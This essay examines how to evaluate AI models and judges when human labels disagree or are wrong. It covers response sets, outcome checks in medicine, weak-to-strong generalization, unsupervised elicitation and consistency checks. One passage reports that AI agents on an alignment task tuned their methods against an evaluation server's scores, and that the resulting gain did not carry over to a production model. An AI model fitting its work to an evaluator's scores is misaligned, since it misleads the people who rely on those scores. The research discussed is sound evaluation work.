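Label distributions show how people divide when each gives one answer, but not how many would also have accepted another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this "forced choice" with *response sets*, in which raters select every answer they consider reasonable.

Suppose 30% of raters call a comment toxic and 70% call it harmless. The 70% might all reject "toxic", or 30% of them might also consider it a reasonable label but have chosen "harmless" because they had to pick one. In the second case, the share of all raters who consider "toxic" reasonable is 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.70, or 51%. A moderator who removes comments when at least half the raters consider "toxic" reasonable would keep this one in the first case and remove it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced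 choices can't distinguish such cases unless the instructions specify what to do when several answers fit.

Making raters choose a single answer can change which AI judge looks best. If a judge and a person both find two answers reasonable but pick different ones, the evaluator records a disagreement. Guerdan and colleagues tested this on 11 rating tasks. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh of eight under forced choice. When the researchers assumed that enough people who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions to keep or remove content were 30% less consistent with people's. Both models are now old. In the final version of the paper, which covers nine models, they report that judges chosen by the standard method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets, which include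 every answer a rater finds reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues modelled the human response sets in these experiments because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The toxicity ranking reversed when they assumed that at least 30% of people who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". They consider this plausible because the two judges that best matched people had rates of 32% and 44%, but that is indirect evidence about people. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could choose several labels but chose only one in 83% of responses. They were labelling sentence pairs rather than judging toxicity, so the rate needs to be measured for each task.

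In the experiments, making that measurement on about 100 items with both kinds of rating was enough to correct the rest almost as well as complete information would. Where possible, it is better to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. If only forced-choice ratings exist, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing distributions instead of majority labels.

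### Whether to keep every competent opinion

Those on Plank's side of the dispute argue that a majority vote destroys information. Giving the parachute caption a single label would mean counting half of a careful panel as wrong. Nie and colleagues also want models scored against the whole distribution of labels, especially on tasks that aim to describe how people use language.

The opposing view is that facts don't depend on how many people believe them. Kucharski quotes the columnist Marilyn vos Savant's remark that "math answers aren't determined by votes". *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (Mermel, 2021) cites a definition of a diagnostic reference standard that also assumes there is a fact, because it refers to the presence or absence of a condition. Suppose a patient has cancer but only 10% of radiologists can see it on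 the scan. A model that reports a 99% chance of cancer has an expected log loss of 4.15 against the radiologists' label distribution, while a model that repeats their 10% has a loss of 0.33. In this case, keeping every opinion preserves the radiologists' error and gives a better score to the model that copies it.

A single image can contain both labelling errors and points on which competent people reasonably disagree. Randall and Heisenberg (2026), in *A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels*, examined a model that predicted a 2023 flood in Italy from rainfall, terrain and other information. Annotators working from satellite pictures had missed water under cloud and left those areas unmarked, so the model lost points for correctly predicting flooding there. More annotators with the same pictures would have left the same gap. The exact edge of a flood,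 however, is ambiguous even in a sharp picture, and two careful people may draw it differently. A label distribution is therefore suitable for the edge, but it would be misleading for the areas under cloud.

The opposing view is therefore right about questions that have one correct answer, such as whether a tumour is malignant or a statement is true. Experts' disagreement about these questions is still worth keeping as uncertainty about that answer, as Stutz and colleagues do. If 40% of dermatologists suspect melanoma, that is a reason to investigate, and a biopsy showing melanoma would show that the other 60% were wrong.

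Plank's position suits questions about people's reactions or ordinary use of language, such as how many readers would find a joke offensive. For these questions, the target is the full distribution of answers, including the minority's. Who the raters are then matters more than how many there are, because a thousand students can give a precise estimate of what students find offensive but a poor estimate of what pensioners find offensive.

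Under either position, someone still has to choose a rule for handling a joke that offends 40% of readers, though a label distribution can inform the choice. Guerdan and colleagues leave that choice to whoever uses the ratings, since a children's website and a political forum may reasonably treat the same joke differently.

### Exceeding the raters when there is no fact

A model can predict a group's verdict better than most of its members do. Kucharski compared the annotators of GoEmotions, the set of Reddit comments described earlier, with their own consensus labels. A BERT model trained on those labels had an F1 of 0.46, higher than 87% of the annotators. But the model may have learned the effects of the two-annotator rule that produced those labels rather than how to recognize emotion in general. It did poorly on other emotion datasets until the researchers trained it on labels from each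 one.

A model can also predict the split better than a small panel can measure it. On questions that divide people 60 to 40, a panel of 24 has a standard error of ten points. A model whose predictions are typically off by five points is as accurate as a panel of about 96. To test this, an evaluator needs a fresh panel whose labels played no part in the model's training.

If the target is one person's judgment, a model could do better than that person by applying their standards more consistently, as Goldberg's formulas did for clinicians, or by predicting the answer they would give after checking their own reasoning. The annotators in *VariErr NLI* sometimes rejected their own labels on review, so a model that predicted those changes would represent their considered views better than their first answers did.

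None of this would make the model more correct than everyone else about whether a joke is offensive. People who believe that moral questions have right answers may think a model could be right about one when most raters are wrong, but measuring its agreement with those raters could not show that it was right.

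## Checking judgments against outcomes, known answers and consistency

When a question has a right answer, an evaluator can look for evidence of it outside the panel that disagreed. The evaluator can wait for the outcome, test a method on questions with known answers, or check whether answers contradict one another. These approaches don't rely on the disputed reference, but each has its own errors.

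### Facebook likes and life outcomes

In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared a computer model with people's Facebook friends as judges of personality. The 86,220 volunteers had filled in a 100-question personality inventory. The model predicted their scores from the pages they had "liked" on Facebook, and friends rated them on a personality questionnaire. The model's predictions correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56, and the friends' ratings at 0.49.

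Both correlations measure agreement with the inventory, which is fallible. Noise in the inventory weakens both in the same proportion, so it can't explain the model's lead. But the model, unlike the friends, was trained on other volunteers' inventories, so it may have been better only at predicting how people describe themselves.

Youyou and colleagues also tested the judgments against life outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The model predicted these better than the friends did, and it predicted some better than the volunteers' own inventory scores did. A model that only reproduced the inventory with added random errors would have done worse than the inventory, so the likes must have contained information that the inventory missed.

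That something may not be personality. Liking a party's page reveals a person's politics directly. Suppose a trait correlates with a political attitude at 0.30. An inventory that correlates with the trait at 0.90, and has only random errors, will correlate with the attitude at 0.27. A model's score correlates with the trait at only 0.60, but the rest of the score correlates with the attitude at 0.20 because of the likes. The model's correlation with the attitude is then

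$$0.6 \times 0.30 + \sqrt{1-0.6^2} \times 0.20 = 0.34.$$

The model is a much worse measure of the trait but predicts the outcome better. To avoid this, an evaluator needs outcomes that the model's inputs don't directly reveal.

### Patients' pain and radiologists' grades

*Machine learning for healthcare that matters* recommends that medical models predict outcomes such as death or reported pain where possible, because training a model to match clinicians treats their current performance as a ceiling. Its main example is a model that Pierson and colleagues built to read knee X-rays. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis on a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the US report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or from knee damage that the grades miss.

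The researchers trained their model on 25,049 X-rays to predict each patient's reported pain, then tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients. On average, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced the gap to 9.7 points, and adjusting for the model's scores reduced it to 6.1. The model also explained more of the gaps by income and education:

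| Gap in reported pain | Explained by radiologists' grades | Explained by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

*Machine learning for healthcare that matters* says the model eliminated racial disparities in X-ray assessment, but more than half of the racial gap in pain remained.

The model predicted pain better than the grades did even among patients of the same race, so it was not just detecting race from the X-ray and guessing the pain from that. When trained on diverse sets of patients, it explained an average of 4.9 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, compared with 2.3 times when trained on a set of the same size without any Black patients.

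The radiologists' grades and other standard X-ray features accounted for 73% of the variation in the model's scores. An evaluator who used those measurements as the reference would have treated the other 27% as error, although some of it probably reflects real sources of pain.

This doesn't make the model better at diagnosing osteoarthritis, because pain is a different target. Pain scores also come from a questionnaire. The model explained only 16% of their variation, while the grades explained 10%. The researchers could not tell which features of the knee the model was using.

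### Cancers found between screenings

If radiologists overlook a tumour on a mammogram, nobody orders a biopsy, and the records show a healthy woman. Some of these tumours are diagnosed before the next screening, often because they cause symptoms. Doctors call such tumours *interval cancers*, and they can reveal mistakes that comparing radiologists' readings would not.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, used interval cancers as the main outcome of a Swedish trial. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, software helped radiologists detect cancers and determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram.

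| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, in The ASCO Post, gives group sizes that imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 with standard screening, a difference that could easily be chance. If the true rates were 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

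The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mainly from more cancers being found at screening, not from fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, while the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even with 93 interval cancers in both groups, sensitivity would have risen from 74% to 78%.

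Later screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers, and others might never have caused harm. There is some evidence that the extra detections were useful, because the gain was in invasive cancers and not in *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. The next round of screening would provide more evidence, because it should find fewer cancers in the AI group if the software led to earlier detection.

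Studies of old mammograms are harder to interpret because radiologists' decisions have already shaped the outcomes. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports that software gave its highest score to 122 of 305 interval cancers, or 40%. The software would not necessarily have caught 40% of the cancers that radiologists missed, because it also gave that score to about 9% of mammograms with a negative outcome. The Swedish trial recalled only about 2% of women, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. When the Norwegian researchers set the software's threshold to match the first radiologist's specificity, it found 68.3% of all the cancers, compared with 68.6% for the radiologist.

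Even that comparison may be unfair to the software. A tumour that radiologists spotted was recorded as a cancer, but a slow-growing one that only the software flagged could remain in the data as a false alarm.

### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that a court can only observe whether suspects reoffend if it releases them. Suppose 500 suspects have long criminal records, and 60% of them would reoffend if released. A judge, who can also see how they behave in court, releases the 100 who seem safest, and 30 of those reoffend. One model puts the risk for people with long records at 60%, and another puts it at 30%. The first model is right about the whole group, because 270 of the 400 jailed suspects would also have reoffended. But the recorded outcomes cover only the released suspects, so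 when the models are scored against them, the second appears exactly right and the first appears to overstate the risk by a factor of two.

More data from the same judge would not help. If the court assigns cases at random and some judges are more lenient, the extra people they release provide some of the missing outcomes, but there will still be none for people whom every judge would jail.

Decisions can also change the outcome. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will get worse, when only 50 would without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 40 of those 50 declines, so 10 patients get worse. The model then seems to have been wrong about 90 patients, although it was wrong about 50. A forecast can also cause the event it predicts. If a widely trusted model predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. If the model had predicted that the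 bank would survive, that forecast might have come true too.

A proxy for the outcome can introduce other errors. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes Obermeyer and colleagues' study of an algorithm that used healthcare costs to identify patients who needed extra care. Black patients had poorer access to care, so their costs were lower than their needs would suggest, and the algorithm underestimated those needs. An evaluator who checked its predictions against actual costs might have found them accurate.

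Citations are a similar proxy for the value of research. TastyBench, the citation benchmark mentioned earlier, ranked 38 reinforcement learning papers by how quickly they gathered citations in their first 15 months. Language models then compared the papers' core ideas, which another model had extracted from the abstracts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the ranking poorly. TastyBench used citation growth because it requires no expert judges, but it calls the measure flawed and does not conclude that the models have worse research taste than people.

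Their caution was justified. Citations also depend on who wrote a paper and how fashionable its subject is. The benchmark only included papers with at least 20 citations, so it can't test whether a model would recognise a project that nobody will care about. With 38 papers, a correlation has to reach about 0.32 to be statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Hiding the correct answers

When no outcome is available, an evaluator can test a method in a domain where the answers are known but hidden from the method. The experiment with coloured shapes described earlier worked this way.

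Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used hidden answers to study how people might train a model that knows more than they do. A small model took the place of the people:

1. Train the small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. It makes many mistakes.
2. Train a much larger model, the student, on those faulty labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels to find out how well it can perform.
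4. Score all three against the correct answers and calculate the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{small model}}{\text{large model with correct labels} - \text{small model}}.$$

If the accuracies are 75%, 60% and 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

Student models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family almost always beat the small models that labelled their training data, but by very different amounts. Across 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap between the labeller's performance and their own when trained on correct labels. They recovered almost none of it on chess puzzles when the weakest models supplied the labels, and only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Rewarding confident answers during training, even when they contradicted the labels, raised recovery on language tasks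 from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest labeller and largest student, but did not work for every task.

The hidden answers also showed that the students were partly predicting the small model's labels, since they agreed with those labels more often than the labels were correct. When the gap between the models was large, a student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as training continued. On language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap. But finding that point requires the correct answers, which would not exist in real use.

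For the same reason, hidden answers lose value if researchers keep using them to choose between methods. Burns and colleagues checked their results against the correct answers many times during development, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) removes the labeller. Its algorithm starts with a few random labels and searches for a set in which a pretrained model can predict each label from the others. It also enforces simple rules, such as that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be correct. Models trained on the resulting labels judged maths solutions and the truth of claims as well as models trained on correct labels.

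Wen and colleagues also tested a task that people do poorly. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to say which was more likely to be the man's. Human annotators were right 60% of the time. The model was right 80% of the time without human labels, the same as when it had correct ones. Because the bloggers had reported their own gender, the researchers could show that the model was more accurate than the annotators.

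### From questions with answers to questions without them

A method that recovers hidden answers in one domain may fail in another, and nobody may notice the failure if that domain has no known answers. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their tests may be too easy. Their models had learned from human writing, which already contains much of the knowledge the tests required. Knowledge that people don't have might be harder to draw out. Future models may also be much better at imitating human mistakes than their student models were at imitating a small model's mistakes.

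Wen and colleagues built a test that their method was bound to fail. They decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and did not tell the model. The method did no better than chance, because a pretrained model has no reason to associate quality with the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes that pretraining supplies the information that labels would otherwise provide, which fits this result. If so, such methods should work best for concepts that people have written about extensively.

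Later tests have been less encouraging. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues designed three challenges for methods of this kind in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). In one, nearly all the training examples were correct. In another, the questions were beyond the model's ability, so a good method should have expressed doubt. None of the methods or combinations the researchers tried did reliably well on all three.

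Success with one model may not carry over to another either. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent a week on the weak-to-strong problem with small Qwen models and recovered 23% of the gap. AI agents then recovered 97% in five days. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that there were nine agents and that they could adapt their methods to scores from an evaluation server. The winning method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production Claude Sonnet model, according to gentic.news.

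Checking a method on easy cases, where people know the answers, may not show whether it can be trusted on hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2026) ranked the examples in six datasets by how thousands of language models had performed on them, and found that training on only easy or only hard examples did not consistently improve performance across the whole range of difficulty.

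*Retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* describes a small test of the same problem. Claude Opus 4.6 made mistakes on an exercise from an Ancient Greek textbook, but corrected them when someone who knew Greek asked the right questions. The challenge was to get the correct answers from the model without knowing any Greek. No attempt with Opus 4.6 worked, but its successor, Opus 4.7, solved the exercise on the first try.

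A test with hidden answers is therefore more informative the more closely it resembles the real task. Its labels should contain the kinds of mistakes that people make, as those in the blog task did, and some domains should stay unused until the method is final. Even then, the domains are not a random sample, because they have answers only where someone was able to check them, and the method may work there for the same reason.

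### Looking for contradictions

If a model gives a team a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, whatever happens in the tournament. Fluri and colleagues turned this idea into a general test. An evaluator finds questions whose true answers must be related in a known way and checks whether the model's answers fit that relationship.

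For yes-or-no questions, contradictions set a minimum error rate. Suppose an evaluator asks pairs of questions whose correct answers must be opposites, such as "Is A better than B?" and "Is B better than A?", with ties ruled out. If the model gives the same answer to both questions in a share $c$ of pairs, exactly one answer in each of those pairs is wrong. In the other pairs, both answers may be right or both wrong, so

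$$\frac{c}{2} \leq \text{error rate} \leq 1 - \frac{c}{2}.$$

A model that contradicts itself in 10% of pairs could have an error rate anywhere from 5% to 95%, and one that never contradicts itself could have an error rate anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. It scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling doesn't affect who should win, but it changed the program's score by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 positions. In another position, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black made the move it had recommended. Such contradictions prove that the program makes mistakes, but not that people would judge those positions better.

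Contradictions were much more common when language models forecast events. The table gives the share of tests with a strong contradiction. In the first row, this means that the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to more than 120% or less than 80%. In the last column, GPT-4 was prompted to consider each question together with its opposite.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the new prompt |
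|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| The same question in different words | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Records and totals that can only move one way | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Conditional probabilities | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Newer models have since replaced both of these, but the last column shows a general risk. The prompt nearly eliminated the contradictions it targeted without making the forecasts more consistent in other ways. If developers train a model to pass a particular check, passing it is weaker evidence that the model's other answers are sound.

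Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after making the suspects' criminal records better or worse. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model denied bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. This low rate is not evidence of good legal judgment, because the model had only a few facts about each suspect, which made it easy to apply a simple rule. A model that denied bail to everyone would also never contradict itself on this test.

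A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance passes the consistency tests for opposites, rewording and conditional probabilities. The annotators in the blog experiment were perfectly consistent but were wrong 40% of the time.

A contradiction also proves error only if the rule behind the test is sound. Two wordings of a question may differ slightly in meaning, so Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand. If competent people could accept either answer, a model that switches between them may be unpredictable without being wrong.

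Where the rule holds, checking contradictions is an efficient way to find mistakes. An expert who rechecks 100 contradictory pairs of yes-or-no judgments will find exactly 100 errors. Estimating the overall error rate also requires checking a random sample of the other pairs, as it does with disagreements between a model and its reference.
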